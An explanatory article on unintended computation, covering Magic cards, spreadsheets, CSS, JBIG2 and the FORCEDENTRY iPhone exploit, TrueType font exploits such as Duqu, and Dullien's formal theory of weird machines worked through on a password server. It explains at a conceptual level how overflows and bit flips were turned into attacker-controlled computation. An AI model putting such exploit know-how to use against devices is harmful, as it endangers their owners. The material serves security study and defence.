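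As a result, no algorithm can determine the winner of every *Magic* game, even when neither player has any decisions left. Churchill and colleagues include a tournament-legal 60-card deck that could set up the machine on the first turn with the right draw.

Churchill and colleagues also had to rule out difficulty that comes from how players describe numbers. Some cards ask players to choose a number, which they may describe in any way they both accept. No general method can tell which of two such descriptions gives the larger number, so Churchill and colleagues require ordinary binary notation. They conjecture that a computer could then always work out the result of a legal move, but proving this might mean examining all 20,000 cards.

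Biderman (2020), in *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic*, restored the players' choices. The machine now starts only after n turns. On each of these turns, Alice or her opponent Bob chooses a number, which the cards write onto the tape. The machine then searches for a solution to an equation containing these numbers, and Alice wins if it finds one. With three turns, Alice can force a win only if she can choose a first number such that, whatever number Bob chooses next, there is a third number for which the equation has a solution.

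Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" can make such statements harder to decide. Biderman showed that, for every n, deciding whether a player can force a win within n moves reaches the corresponding level of difficulty. Deciding whether a player has a winning strategy at all is therefore harder than the problems at any of these levels, and even an imaginary device that solved the halting problem couldn't do it.

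The cards still compute only what a Turing machine can. The extra difficulty comes from choosing moves well against every possible reply from the opponent. Similar work on other card games includes *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) and *Deciding winning strategies in Yu-Gi-Oh! TCG is hard* (2026).

### Spreadsheets before and after LAMBDA

Boing Boing's *implementing a turing machine* (2013) reported that Felienne Hermans, Daan van Berkel and some friends spent a weekend building a Turing machine from Excel formulas. A formula can't overwrite the cells it reads, so each row of their spreadsheet holds the entire tape at one moment, and the formulas in the next row compute the tape one step later. Hermans notes that the machine takes 1,832 steps to compute 3 to the power of 3.

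Each step uses a row, so the user must fill in enough rows in advance, and an Excel sheet has only 1,048,576. Microsoft Research's *LAMBDA* (2021), which presents a new Excel function, says that, for this reason, Hermans's machine doesn't strictly prove Turing completeness. A sheet with a fixed number of ordinary formulas and no circular references always finishes calculating.

LAMBDA, which Microsoft announced in December 2020, lets users define functions in Excel's formula language. These functions can call each other and themselves to any depth, and a recursive function can carry out the unbounded search from Kleene's theorem within a single cell. Microsoft Research presented the resulting Turing completeness as a benefit, so it was not accidental. The first release had some restrictions, which the developers expected to lift.

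### PowerPoint and two versions of Doom

Tom Wildenhain's PowerPoint machine, which appeared at a humorous computer science conference in 2017, reads its program from punch cards on a slide, according to Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017). As in the later *Magic* machine, there are no real choices, but the PowerPoint machine needs a person to click for every step.

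The 1993 game Doom has become a popular test for unusual computers. Dimitri Mitropoulos spent a year getting it to run in the types of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds. The compiler uses these types to find mistakes before a program runs. *TypeScript types can run DOOM* (Willison, 2025) reports that Mitropoulos used them to build a virtual machine with the 116 WebAssembly instructions that Doom needs. The type definitions came to 177 terabytes, and the first frame took 12 days. The compiler did all this computation while checking types, so a type checker can act as a computer.

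In 2026 Artem Lytkin ran Doom with regular expressions, patterns for finding and replacing text. Tom's Hardware's *Daring coder gets Doom running with regular expressions* describes a 96-megabyte string that holds the processor's registers, the memory and the screen. Each frame takes nearly 14 million substitutions and about three minutes. Tom's Hardware suggests that regular expressions meet all the requirements for a programming language, but this requires applying substitutions repeatedly to their own output, since a single substitution isn't enough.

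Running Doom doesn't prove universality, because Doom is one program that needs a limited amount of memory. The virtual machines are better evidence, since they could run other programs too.

### Who supplies the loop and the memory

The person who operates a construction must not do any of the computation. Fox-Epstein and Jonas agreed that a fixed sequence of actions is acceptable because one could build a device with a crank to perform it. Churchill's earlier *Magic* machine also requires the assumption that its players cooperate, since they can refuse to. If the actions are fixed, the need for a person to perform them matters little to a mathematician, but it matters to an attacker because few people would click through thousands of steps. x86CSS avoids this problem by running as soon as the page opens.

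Memory must be able to grow while the rules stay the same. If each larger problem needs a larger set of rules, every set still describes a finite machine. Jonas raised this objection to the original CSS page. It also applies to x86CSS, whose stylesheet needs a separate variable and separate conditions for every memory cell, so adding memory requires adding CSS.

David Eppstein's *Linkage* (2026) takes a middle position on Cherlin's Turing machine, whose tape also has a fixed length. Such a machine can run any computation if the amount of tape needed is known in advance. But whether it halts is decidable, because it has only finitely many possible states.

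No checker could go through all the states of x86CSS, because its 1.5 kilobytes of memory alone allow 2^12,288 of them. A designer who wants predictable behavior therefore can't rely on finite memory alone, and needs a limit on running time or a much simpler language.

### Encodings and infinite starting patterns

Converting a problem into the system's own form must not solve the problem. A format that can only display a 0 or a 1 could "compute" the answer to any yes-or-no question if the person preparing the file were allowed to work out the answer first. For this reason, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcova (2025), who checked Cook's Rule 110 proof, argue that a universality claim can't be separated from the work needed to translate between the system's behavior and the computation it represents.

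Rule 110 shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as Turing complete. Theorists often call a system like this weakly universal because it needs an infinite repeating background around the input. Richard (2008), in *Rule 110: Universality and Catenations*, notes that cellular automata act on infinite rows and never halt, so it is difficult to agree on a standard definition of how they simulate a Turing machine.

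A web page can hold only a finite row of cells. If the ends of a ten-cell row are joined in a ring, only 1,024 different rows are possible, so the automaton must repeat one within 1,024 steps. A longer row can run for more steps before its limited length matters. Each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors, so its value after 1,000 steps depends on at most 2,001 cells of the starting row. A finite piece of Cook's pattern is therefore enough for any given number of steps, but if nobody knows when the computation will end, someone has to keep supplying more of the pattern.

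There has also been a dispute over whether a Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. In 2007 Stephen Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof either way, and Alex Smith, an undergraduate, won the prize that October. Smith's proof starts the machine on an infinite tape whose pattern doesn't repeat. He argued that a process too weak to be universal can produce this pattern, so the universality must come from the machine.

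The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that the same reasoning would classify some machines known to be too weak as universal. Combining two parts that are too weak on their own can produce a universal machine. For example, a finite-state machine with one stack becomes Turing-complete when given a second, because two stacks can act as a tape, as in Dolan's proof. Smith's proof therefore doesn't establish universality in the usual sense, in which a machine starts with a finite input on an otherwise blank tape. It can still count as a proof under a broader definition, so anyone citing the result should state which definition they are using.

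### Specifications, products and a claim about TLS

A claim about a language's specification applies to every correct implementation, while a claim about one program may stop being true after an update. Rebane uses features from the CSS specification, but so far only Chromium-based browsers support all of them. Researchers have shown that versions of *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Mario Kart* are undecidable, but the proofs need custom levels that the published games don't contain, so Biderman doesn't count them as results about the real games.

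In *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (August 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues argue that any implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, can compute any computable function if it has memory, arithmetic, conditionals and iteration. Their proof matches parts of TLS to parts of a Turing machine. For example, data attached to a connection serves as the tape, and renegotiation, in which the two sides agree on new encryption settings, serves as the loop.

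These ingredients alone don't make a system Turing-complete. A kitchen timer stores a number, subtracts 1, checks for 0 and repeats, but it can't run any other program. Collins and colleagues don't show how to encode a Turing machine's tape and rules in a TLS connection, and they acknowledge that their proofs are sketches. One of the two programs they call Turing-complete is a small server whose relevant memory is a record of whether it has approved the connection. They don't show how that record could grow into an unlimited tape.

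Their attack on this server does work. The server is supposed to release secret data only over strongly encrypted connections, but it checks the encryption only once. A client can connect with strong encryption, renegotiate to a weaker kind and then receive the data. The attack takes one renegotiation and doesn't need a universal computer. The fix is to check again whenever the settings change, as their second program does. They tested both programs only with OpenSSL 1.1.1w, a version that no longer receives security updates.

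The main constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | What repeats the step | Memory with fixed rules | Encoding and starting pattern | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Rule 110 page | A person pressing keys | Limited by the width built into the rules | Finite row, though Cook's proof needs an infinite one | One page of CSS and HTML |
| Repaired Rule 110 page | A person pressing keys | Unlimited if a server keeps sending HTML | Cook's infinite repeating patterns | CSS and HTML as specified |
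| x86CSS | An animation | 1.5 kilobytes by default | Finite, from an ordinary compiler | Specified features, so far only in Chromium |
| *Magic* (2019) | Compulsory card effects | Unlimited | Finite and fully described | The game's rules |
| Excel without LAMBDA | One row of formulas per step | Limited by the size of the sheet | Finite and fully described | Excel formulas |
| Excel with LAMBDA | Functions that call themselves | Unlimited in principle | Finite, as in an ordinary programming language | The formula language, with limits in the first release |
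| TLS | Renegotiation | No unlimited tape shown | No explicit encoding | A general claim, tested on one OpenSSL version |

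## The PDF image decoder and the font interpreter

A PDF file can contain scanned pages and fonts, and a PDF reader needs a separate interpreter for each. JBIG2, a compression format for black-and-white scans, has no intended programming features, but attackers built a small computer out of its drawing commands in 2021. TrueType, the format behind many familiar fonts, includes a programming language by design. Attackers have used both formats to break into phones or PCs.

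### A scan disguised as an animation

In 2021 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, captured an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone. The attack, FORCEDENTRY, came from NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, figured out how it worked. It was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim didn't have to open anything. The sender needed only the victim's phone number or Apple account name.

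Apple wanted animated GIFs in messages to loop forever, so the phone made a modified copy of any attachment with a name ending in .gif before it showed the message. The copying code ignored the name and guessed the format from the file's contents, which exposed the decoders for more than 20 image formats to messages from strangers. The attackers sent a PDF with a .gif name and a JBIG2 image inside. The phone decoded the file outside BlastDoor, the tightly restricted process that Apple had built to handle untrusted messages.

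### Drawing letters with logical operators

JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s, when storage and bandwidth were scarce. A scanned page contains many nearly identical letters, so a JBIG2 encoder stores one copy of each shape and a list of the places where it appears. The decoder then draws each shape at its listed places on the page. An encoder that matches shapes too loosely can replace a character with a similar one, and Beer and Groß mention scanned invoices whose numbers changed this way.

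Even a correct match is slightly off, because no two scanned letters are exactly alike. A file can fix this through refinement, in which it also stores the difference between the shape and the original letter. The encoder computes the difference with XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Applying XOR again restores the original, as in this row of five pixels:

| | Pixels |
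|---|---|
| Stored shape | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Original letter | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Difference (shape XOR original) | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Shape XOR difference | 0 1 1 0 1 |

The JBIG Committee's *14492 FCD* (1999), a late draft of the standard, defines four logical operators for combining a new region with the page: AND, OR, XOR and XNOR, the inverse of XOR. Each has an ordinary use in drawing. For example, AND can clear part of the page so that another image fits there. A refinement can start from what is already on the page, so a drawing command can depend on the results of earlier ones.

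### How the page lost its edges

Before drawing text, the decoder counts the shapes in all the dictionaries that a command refers to and reserves memory for that many entries. Apple's decoder, which used code from the open-source PDF reader Xpdf, kept this count in a 32-bit number. Such a number returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295. The attackers made the count pass this limit and end at a small value. The decoder then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it.

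The copying would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed the decoder, but the attackers had arranged the memory so that the first excess writes replaced entries in the decoder's list of segments, the commands that make up a JBIG2 file. The replacements were of the wrong type, so the decoder skipped them and the copying stopped.

The last few writes landed on the record that describes the page and changed its height to a huge number. The decoder uses the height to check that a drawing command stays on the page, so the check accepted positions far outside the page. Drawing commands could then read and change other parts of the program's memory, including the page's own record. This would count as a weird state in the formal theory of weird machines, because the record described a page that didn't exist.

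The attackers still didn't know where anything was in memory, because iPhones load software at unpredictable addresses. They had to find some addresses and calculate others from them. In an attack on a web browser, a script can do this, but JBIG2 has no scripts, and its decoder goes through the commands only once.

### From four operators to an adder

A drawing command can cover a single pixel, which is one bit of memory. Beer and Groß explain that two such commands, AND followed by XOR with 1, make a NAND gate:

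| A | B | A AND B | (A AND B) XOR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND is enough to build every other logic gate, and therefore any circuit. To add two numbers, for instance, a circuit works through the columns from right to left, as a person does on paper. Each column has a bit a from the first number, a bit b from the second and a carry c from the column before:

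sum = (a XOR b) XOR c

new carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

If all three bits are 1, then a XOR b is 0, so the sum is 1 and the new carry is also 1, giving binary 11, or 3. The circuit computes a XOR b once and uses it for both the sum and the carry, so each column takes five gates and a textbook 64-bit adder takes 320.

Testing two 64-bit numbers for equality takes 64 XNOR gates to compare the pairs of bits and 63 AND gates to combine the results, for a total of 127. A circuit can then use the final output, s, to choose between two bits x and y by computing (s AND x) OR ((NOT s) AND y). This does the same job as Dolan's trick of selecting a memory address with mov.

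The attackers used over 70,000 segment commands to define a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. It searched the phone's memory and did arithmetic on what it found. If every command were one gate of an adder, 70,000 commands would be enough for fewer than 220 64-bit additions. The real number would have been lower, because drawing overwrites what was on the canvas, so a circuit has to copy any bit it will need again.

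### Whether the machine was Turing-complete

Beer and Groß call JBIG2 "turing-complete" in a heading and argue that its operators can compute any computable function because they can form NAND gates. A circuit of NAND gates can compute any function with a fixed number of input and output bits, but a Turing machine can take input of any length.

JBIG2 has no way to repeat a command. According to the JBIG Committee's draft, a segment can refer only to earlier segments, and the decoder fetches the regions of a page one after another until none are left. A JBIG2 file is therefore a straight-line program that always finishes. It cannot perform the unbounded search in Kleene's theorem, so JBIG2 is not Turing-complete in the strict sense.

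Attackers who control a program's memory could in principle add a loop, perhaps by changing the decoder's record of its place in the file. The loop would make the machine more powerful, but Beer and Groß describe a single pass.

A harmless font from June 2026 illustrates the same limit. It turns text between square brackets into a QR code, using only tables that replace some glyphs (drawn characters) with others. Paris (2026) describes the design as a finite circuit with every step laid out in advance. The smallest QR code in the design has 152 data bits and 56 check bits, which help a scanner correct errors. Each check bit is the XOR of a fixed set of data bits. The font has one rule per data bit. If the bit is 1, the rule flips every check bit that depends on it. In total this takes about 4,000 flipping actions.

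This font can encode up to 17 characters, and no rule matches if someone types an eighteenth. The project's page, *Jim's TrueType QR Code Font*, offers separate fonts for 32 and 53 characters, because a longer input needs a larger circuit. Jonas objected to the same kind of limit in the first CSS version of Rule 110. In *QR code renderer in a TrueType font*, the font's maker, foodevl, credits a mix of Gemini, GPT and Claude with putting the font together, so AI models can already help build such circuits.

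### Why a bounded computation was enough

The attackers didn't need a universal computer. In a second post, Beer and Groß explain that the logic circuit was used only to make the phone evaluate an expression hidden in the file. A phone's addresses have a fixed length and its memory is finite, so the attackers could plan a search with a fixed number of steps. A checker that proved that decoding finishes for every JBIG2 file would have accepted this one.

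A circuit inside a correct decoder would have been of little use to the sender, because it could combine only pixels from the file, and the sender could work out the resulting picture beforehand. The overflow let the circuit change memory and use addresses that the sender couldn't know.

The hidden expression was written in another restricted language, NSExpression, which Apple's programmers use to filter lists, for example to find all names that begin with t. Until 2007 its function expressions offered only five built-in operations: sum, count, minimum, maximum and average. Apple then extended them so they could call almost any method in the system's libraries, which effectively made them a scripting language.

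The attackers' expression deleted the .gif file to hide the attack. It also sent a second expression to the process that handles the phone's cellular connection, outside the restrictions on the image decoder. This second expression reported the phone's model and software version to a server, then downloaded and ran the next stage.

The overflow was a QUIRK, while the filter language was a case of DATA, because it worked as Apple had designed it. Apple had to repair them separately. It fixed the overflow in September 2021 and moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15.0. In iOS 15.1 it greatly restricted the expressions, forbidding some operations with significant side effects, such as creating and destroying objects.

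### BLASTPASS, where no circuit turned up

Apple released a fix for another NSO attack, BLASTPASS, in September 2023. Like the earlier one, this attack sent an image in a misnamed file through Apple's messaging service and exploited a bug in a decompressor. The image was in WebP, a newer format that can apply reversible transformations to pixels. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (March 2025), Beer began with the hunch that the attackers had built another weird machine from these transformations.

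Beer writes that the hunch was "completely wrong". The compressed image data was only 1,052 bytes long, and nearly all of it was there to trigger the bug. The decoder also detected the error soon after the memory was damaged and stopped reading the image, so no later drawing commands could have run. The rest of the 5.5-megabyte file was mostly metadata that arranged the phone's memory in advance. A second image in the same package then overwrote part of a pointer, so the phone treated the attackers' data as one of its own objects.

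The attackers needed no circuit mainly because they already knew the addresses. Beer found correct addresses for the targeted phone written directly into the file. The working theory is that a separate attack, through Apple's home automation system, had obtained them first. The attackers could therefore do in advance the arithmetic that FORCEDENTRY had to do on the phone.

BLASTPASS also went on to evaluate a large NSExpression. It ran on a version of iOS released after Apple's restrictions, so those restrictions didn't end the use of such expressions in attacks.

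### A programming language for fonts

Apple released TrueType in 1991. A TrueType font describes each letter as an outline, which the font engine must convert to pixels. According to Apple's *Font Engine*, the engine scales the outline to the right size, adjusts it to the pixel grid by following the font's instructions, and fills in the pixels. The second step is called hinting. Without it, a vertical stroke that should be 1.4 pixels wide might come out one pixel wide in one letter and two in the next.

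The instructions form a bytecode, a compact language for an interpreter. Most take their inputs from the top of a stack and leave their results there. Others save numbers in storage slots, read them back, run a block only if a condition holds, or call functions the font defines. In *Anatomy of Duqu exploit*, Teblin (2012) counted more than 120 instructions. A font program is therefore a case of DATA in which the designers intended the computation, although they meant it for moving the points of an outline.

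In April 2026, Hackaday's *Running DOOM On…a TrueType Font?* reported on a font by a developer named Artem that draws the walls of a Doom-style game. The font's bytecode takes up about 6.5 kilobytes. It uses ray casting, which follows a line from the player's position for each column of the screen until the line hits a wall. The font draws nearer walls taller.

The announcement of the project, *TTF-DOOM*, lists some of the difficulties. Multiplying 1 by 4 gives 0, because the instruction divides the product by 64. The division suits hinting, which measures lengths in sixty-fourths of a pixel, so two pixels times three is 128 × 192 / 64 = 384, or six pixels. The language also has no while loop, so Artem's compiler turns every loop into a function that calls itself. FreeType, a widely used font library, lets these calls nest only about 64 deep.

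The font runs only part of the project, which is not a port of the original game. A web page passes the player's movements to the font by changing its variation axes, which normally control features such as the thickness of letters. The font can compute a view of a maze, but it can only change the positions of a glyph's points.

### How attackers used font programs

The Duqu malware of 2011 used a font to exploit a flaw in Windows. According to the official record, NVD's *CVE-2011-3402*, the flaw was in the part of the kernel that reads TrueType fonts, and a Word document or a web page could deliver the font. The kernel controls the whole computer, so a font program that escaped from this interpreter gained the same control.

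Teblin's analysis shows the same pattern as in FORCEDENTRY. Fonts can contain small ready-made bitmaps, and the code that handled them failed to check one position before writing to memory. The attackers used this bug to change the recorded size of a table of numbers that font programs may modify. A valid font instruction could then write past the table's real end and replace the address of a routine in the interpreter. When a later instruction, also valid, called that routine, the attackers' machine code ran instead.

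Wolf, in *CVE-2011-3402 Technical Analysis*, reported that criminals later copied the entire Duqu font into ready-made attack kits.

Operation Triangulation, an iPhone attack that the security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' phones, exploited an undocumented instruction in Apple's font interpreter. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, the instruction, called ADJUST, had existed since the early 1990s, and only Apple's interpreter had it. A patch removed ADJUST, but Apple's advisory, as recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2023-41990* (2023), described the fix only as "improved handling of caches". Someone who studied the public manual wouldn't have found the instruction, but a checker that accepted only documented instructions would have rejected the attack's font.

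### Rewriting the interpreter without changing a pixel

Apple replaced its hinting interpreter, written in C, with one written in Swift in the fall 2025 releases of its operating systems. C lets a program write outside the memory it has reserved, but Swift is memory-safe, meaning that it normally prevents such writes. For example, a Swift program checks that a position lies within a list before using it, and stops if it doesn't.

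Apple could not drop hinting because some older fonts are illegible unless their instructions run, although modern screens are sharp enough to display most fonts well without it. In remarks collected in *Rewriting Apple’s TrueType Hinting Interpreter in Swift* (2026), Scott Perry of Apple's security team added that at least one font for Chinese, Japanese or Korean text uses hinting to position the strokes of its characters. Perry cited Hyrum's law, an informal rule that if a system has enough users, someone will depend on each of its behaviors.

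In *Swift at Apple*, Perry explains that the team therefore defined correctness as producing exactly the same pixels as the C version. They kept the new code's structure nearly identical to the old and ran the same tests on both. One set of tests covered 99.7% of the code. For the other, they used an automated tool to reduce 10 million PDF files to 4,200 that still exercised all the same code. These files contained 25,572 fonts with 27 million glyphs, and the team compared the two interpreters' results for each glyph under four transformations. The test code was nearly four times as long as the interpreter.

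The new version is 13% faster on average. It wasn't at first, partly because copying each glyph's data from C to Swift and back took around 20% of the running time. The team removed the copying by giving Swift checked access to the original C data. Swift still doesn't automatically check a few statements at the boundary between the languages, so programmers had to verify them by hand. Perry reports that nobody has found a bug in the new interpreter since Apple switched it on.

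### What memory safety leaves untouched

The rewrite addresses errors like the one Duqu exploited, in which font instructions write outside a table. Swift also stops a program by default when an addition overflows, so FORCEDENTRY would have failed at its first step if the JBIG2 decoder had been written in Swift.

The new interpreter accepts the same language, so font programs can still do everything the format permits, including branching, calling functions and computing for as long as the interpreter's limits allow. Memory safety fixes one kind of QUIRK, but the power that comes through DATA is part of what Apple promised to preserve. Because the new interpreter must produce identical pixels, it should also reproduce any drawing mistakes in the old one.

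The tests also have limits. Coverage of 99.7% means almost every line ran at least once, but an attacker looks for unusual combinations of values within those lines. Testing millions of real glyphs gives good evidence that ordinary fonts will look the same, but weaker evidence about malicious fonts. Verified parsers go further by replacing tests with proofs.

Memory safety would not have stopped the second half of FORCEDENTRY. Beer and Groß found that the expressions escaped the decoder's restrictions without corrupting memory, and that hardware protections against memory errors made no difference. The phone's software evaluated the expressions correctly, and they had enough privileges to do harm.

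Reducing that kind of power requires a smaller language. Apple does this for fonts in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. According to Perry, the browser engine in this mode uses a "Safe Font Parser" that supports only a subset of font features.

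## The formal theory of weird machines, worked on a password store

The attackers behind FORCEDENTRY and Duqu each used a bug to put a program into a state its designers hadn't planned for, then steered it with valid drawing commands or font instructions. Thomas Dullien developed a formal theory of this pattern, and his *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* applies it to an invented server simple enough to check by hand. The preprint dates from 2017, and according to Dartmouth, *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computing* published the paper that December.

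### The machine the programmer wanted

A client sends the server two 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the server already holds a pair with that password, it prints the stored secret and deletes the pair. The server can hold up to 5,000 pairs. It prints 0 as an error message if it has no room for a new pair or if either number is 0.

Dullien calls the machine in this description the intended finite-state machine. It has one state for every possible collection of stored pairs, and each input moves it from one state to another. A finite-state machine is enough because real computers have finite memory. By definition, the intended machine does exactly what the programmer wants, so it has no bugs. But the programmer only has a general-purpose computer, and has to write a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. A bug is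 a failure of this imitation, so defining a bug requires specifying the intended machine.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

The state of the real computer consists of the contents of its memory and the line of the program it will run next. Two mappings connect these states to those of the intended machine. Instantiation, written γ, maps an intended state to the set of computer states that can represent it. Abstraction, written α, maps a computer state to the intended state it represents. Many computer states represent no intended state, so α is a partial mapping.

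An intended state can have millions of representations. If a program keeps its pairs in 5,000 numbered slots, two pairs can occupy them in 5,000 × 4,999 (nearly 25 million) ways. All of these represent the same intended state, because a collection has no order.

The mappings divide the computer's states into three groups:

| Kind of state | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sane | α maps it to a state of the intended machine | The server holds two pairs with different passwords |
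| Transitory | It lies between two sane states, and the computer will complete the intended transition whatever input comes next, before it prints anything | The server has written a new password to memory but not yet the secret |
| Weird | Neither of these | The server holds two pairs with the same password |

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or a damaged file on disk can lead to a weird state. The program usually has no way to detect this, so it keeps applying operations that its author wrote for sane states, and these typically turn one weird state into another. Dullien defines the weird machine as the resulting computing device. It starts in an initial weird state and stops if the computer returns to a sane or transitory state.

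The inputs are the weird machine's instructions, because each input makes the program carry out one of its operations. A programmer thinks of the code and the contents of memory as the program and the input as data, while an attacker thinks of the input as a program that operates on the contents of memory. The two views are mathematically equivalent. The difference doesn't matter while the computer can reach only sane states, but in a weird state the attacker's inputs can have effects that nobody designed.

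An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. Dullien described three steps in 2011: setup, instantiation and programming. In the formal theory, setup means choosing a suitable sane state to start from, instantiation means entering a weird state, and programming means sending the right inputs from there. The attacker has to work out what the weird machine's instructions do, since they are a by-product of how someone wrote the original program.

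### A game that defines a break-in

The theory needs an explicit security property because not every malfunction is a security problem. Informally, nobody should obtain a secret stored on the password server without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game, as cryptographers do.

The attacker first commits to a strategy, which may include random choices. The defender then picks a password and a secret at random. The attacker's strategy exchanges some number of inputs and outputs with the server, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker's strategy gets another series of exchanges. The server is secure if

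P(the server prints the defender's secret) ≤ n / 2³²

where n is the total number of inputs from the attacker. In other words, no strategy may do better than guessing. With a million inputs, the attacker's chance must be no more than about 1 in 4,300.

For the comparison of two implementations, the attacker may also stop the program once, at any point during the second series of exchanges, flip one chosen bit of memory and let the program continue. The attacker can't change the first seven memory cells, which serve as the processor's registers, or the program's code, which is stored separately. Dullien made this attacker unrealistically strong on purpose, because a server that withstands it will also withstand weaker ones. Real attackers have flipped bits, however, by exploiting Rowhammer, a hardware flaw that lets software flip bits in memory it has no access to.

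### How the linked list leaks the secret

One implementation uses linked lists to avoid searching all 5,000 places. Each record has three cells, which hold a password, a secret and a link (the address of the next record). One list connects the records in use and another connects the free ones. When the server deletes a pair, it puts the record at the front of the free list and sets its link to the address of the record that was previously first.

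In the example, the attacker stores three pairs, and the defender's pair goes into the fourth record, which starts at cell 9. The attacker then retrieves two of the three pairs and stores two new ones in their place. This changes the order of the list, so the record at cell 3 now links to the one at cell 6, directly before the defender's. The server is still in a sane state.

The link from the record at cell 3 contains the number 6, or 110 in binary. The attacker flips the last bit, which makes it 111, or 7. The server will now start reading the next record one cell too late:

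| Cell | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Attacker's password | Attacker's secret | Link | Defender's password | Defender's secret |
| Role after the flip | Skipped | Password | Secret | Link | Not part of this record |

The attacker chose the number in cell 7 and can therefore send it as a password. The server finds a match, prints the contents of cell 8 and deletes cells 7 to 9 as if they were a record. As part of the deletion, it writes the address of the first free record into cell 9, which it treats as the link. That address is 12, because four records of three cells come before it, so the defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12, and the server prints the defender's secret.

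Two inputs were enough to program this weird machine. The first worked as an instruction to replace an unknown password with a known number, although the server has no such function. The processor followed the program's normal path throughout the attack, so control-flow integrity, a defense that only checks where a program jumps, would not have detected anything.

### Why a flip doesn't help against a flat array

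The other implementation keeps the pairs in a flat array of 5,000 slots with two cells each, and searches from the beginning for a matching password or an empty slot. This is slower, but the array has no links, so a damaged cell can't send the server to the wrong address.

Dullien (2016), in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, the slides for an earlier talk, goes through the possible flips for an attacker who can act only while the server waits for input:

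| Where the flip lands | Result | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A stored password | A sane state with a different password | Nothing, since someone who doesn't know the old password doesn't know the new one either |
| A stored secret | A sane state with a different secret | Nothing, since the password still protects it |
| The password cell of an empty slot | A weird state with an extra pair whose secret is 0 | The server can be made to print 0 once |
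| The secret cell of an empty slot | A weird state | Nothing, since the server treats the slot as empty and overwrites it |

The preprint gives a more general proof for an attacker who can interrupt the program at any point. It shows that an attacker who cannot flip bits can imitate one who can. Suppose the bit-flipping attacker stored a secret under the password 8 and flips a bit to change the password to 9. The other attacker can get the same result by retrieving the secret with the password 8 and storing it again under 9.

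The imitator may also need the pair to be in a particular slot. The server always uses the first empty slot, so the imitator fills the earlier slots with dummy pairs and removes them afterwards. Filling and emptying the slots each take at most 4,999 inputs, and Dullien rounds the total up to 10,000.

A flip can also give two stored pairs the same password, which is a weird state. The server then returns whichever pair comes first in the array. The imitator can get the same outputs by using a password that neither side has used. Such a password must exist, because an attacker who had tried them all would have made over four billion guesses and wouldn't need a bug.

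The conclusion is that a bit-flipping attacker gains at most what 10,000 extra inputs would give an ordinary one.

### Checking the proof

The proof assumes that the flat-array program is secure when nobody flips any bits. It also depends on two lemmas that Dullien leaves the reader to verify by inspecting the code. One describes the transitory states, and the other lists everything a bit flip can do.

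The list omits flips in empty slots. The slides include them, but assume that both cells of an empty slot contain 0. In the preprint's code, the server clears only the password when it deletes a pair, and the secret stays in memory. If an attacker flips one bit to change the cleared password from 0 to 4, the slot contains a valid pair again, and anyone who sends 4 will receive the old secret.

This doesn't refute the theorem, because the defender in the game never retrieves the secret. In the game, the server has already printed any secret that remains in an empty slot. On a real server, the owner would eventually retrieve the secret, and an attacker with one flip could then obtain it too. Adding one instruction to clear the secret as well would prevent this.

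The slides also leave out the case of two equal passwords, which the preprint covers. The code for the linked-list version never removes a deleted record from the list of records in use, although the slides describe this step. These slips occurred with programs of only 45 and 66 lines, so inspection would be a weak basis for a proof about anything much larger.

The last step of the proof also has a gap. Dullien wants to show that a flip can't even double the attacker's chance, which would be worth one bit of the secret. The imitation shows that an attacker with n inputs and one flip has a chance of at most (n + 10,000) / 2³². That is below twice the guessing bound only if n is at least 10,000:

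| Attacker's inputs | Chance by guessing, per million | Twice that chance | Limit shown by the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 2.56 |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| 100,000 | 23.3 | 46.6 | 25.6 |

For shorter attacks, the proof doesn't rule out that a flip multiplies the attacker's chance several times. But the chance stays tiny, since 10,000 extra guesses add only about 2.3 in a million. The gap in the proof doesn't imply that an attack exists, and stating the weaker limit would repair the theorem.

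The choice of attacker matters more. If the attacker could flip a bit in a register, the flat array would fail too. After the server finds a matching password, a register holds the address of the secret to print. If the addresses of the attacker's and defender's secrets differ in a single bit, flipping that bit then would make the server print the defender's secret. The attacker could arrange this by storing pairs in the right slots. An attacker who could overwrite a whole cell could simply replace the defender's password. The theorem doesn't cover either of these attackers, or one who can flip two bits.

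The example separates provable correctness from non-exploitability, which are easy to confuse. In Dullien's slides, a program is provably correct if software alone can't bring it into a weird state, and non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads back to a harmless sane one. A linked-list server with a complete proof of correctness could still leak its secrets after a hardware fault.

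### Why Turing completeness is the wrong measure

Security researchers often demonstrate the power of an attack technique by showing that it is Turing-complete. Dullien calls this a misuse of the term. The slides give the example of a program built to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer that is Turing-complete if its counters can grow without limit. The program's users can run any computation without violating any security property.

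The reverse is also possible. The attacker of the password server needed only one bit flip and two well-chosen inputs, with no loops and hardly any arithmetic.

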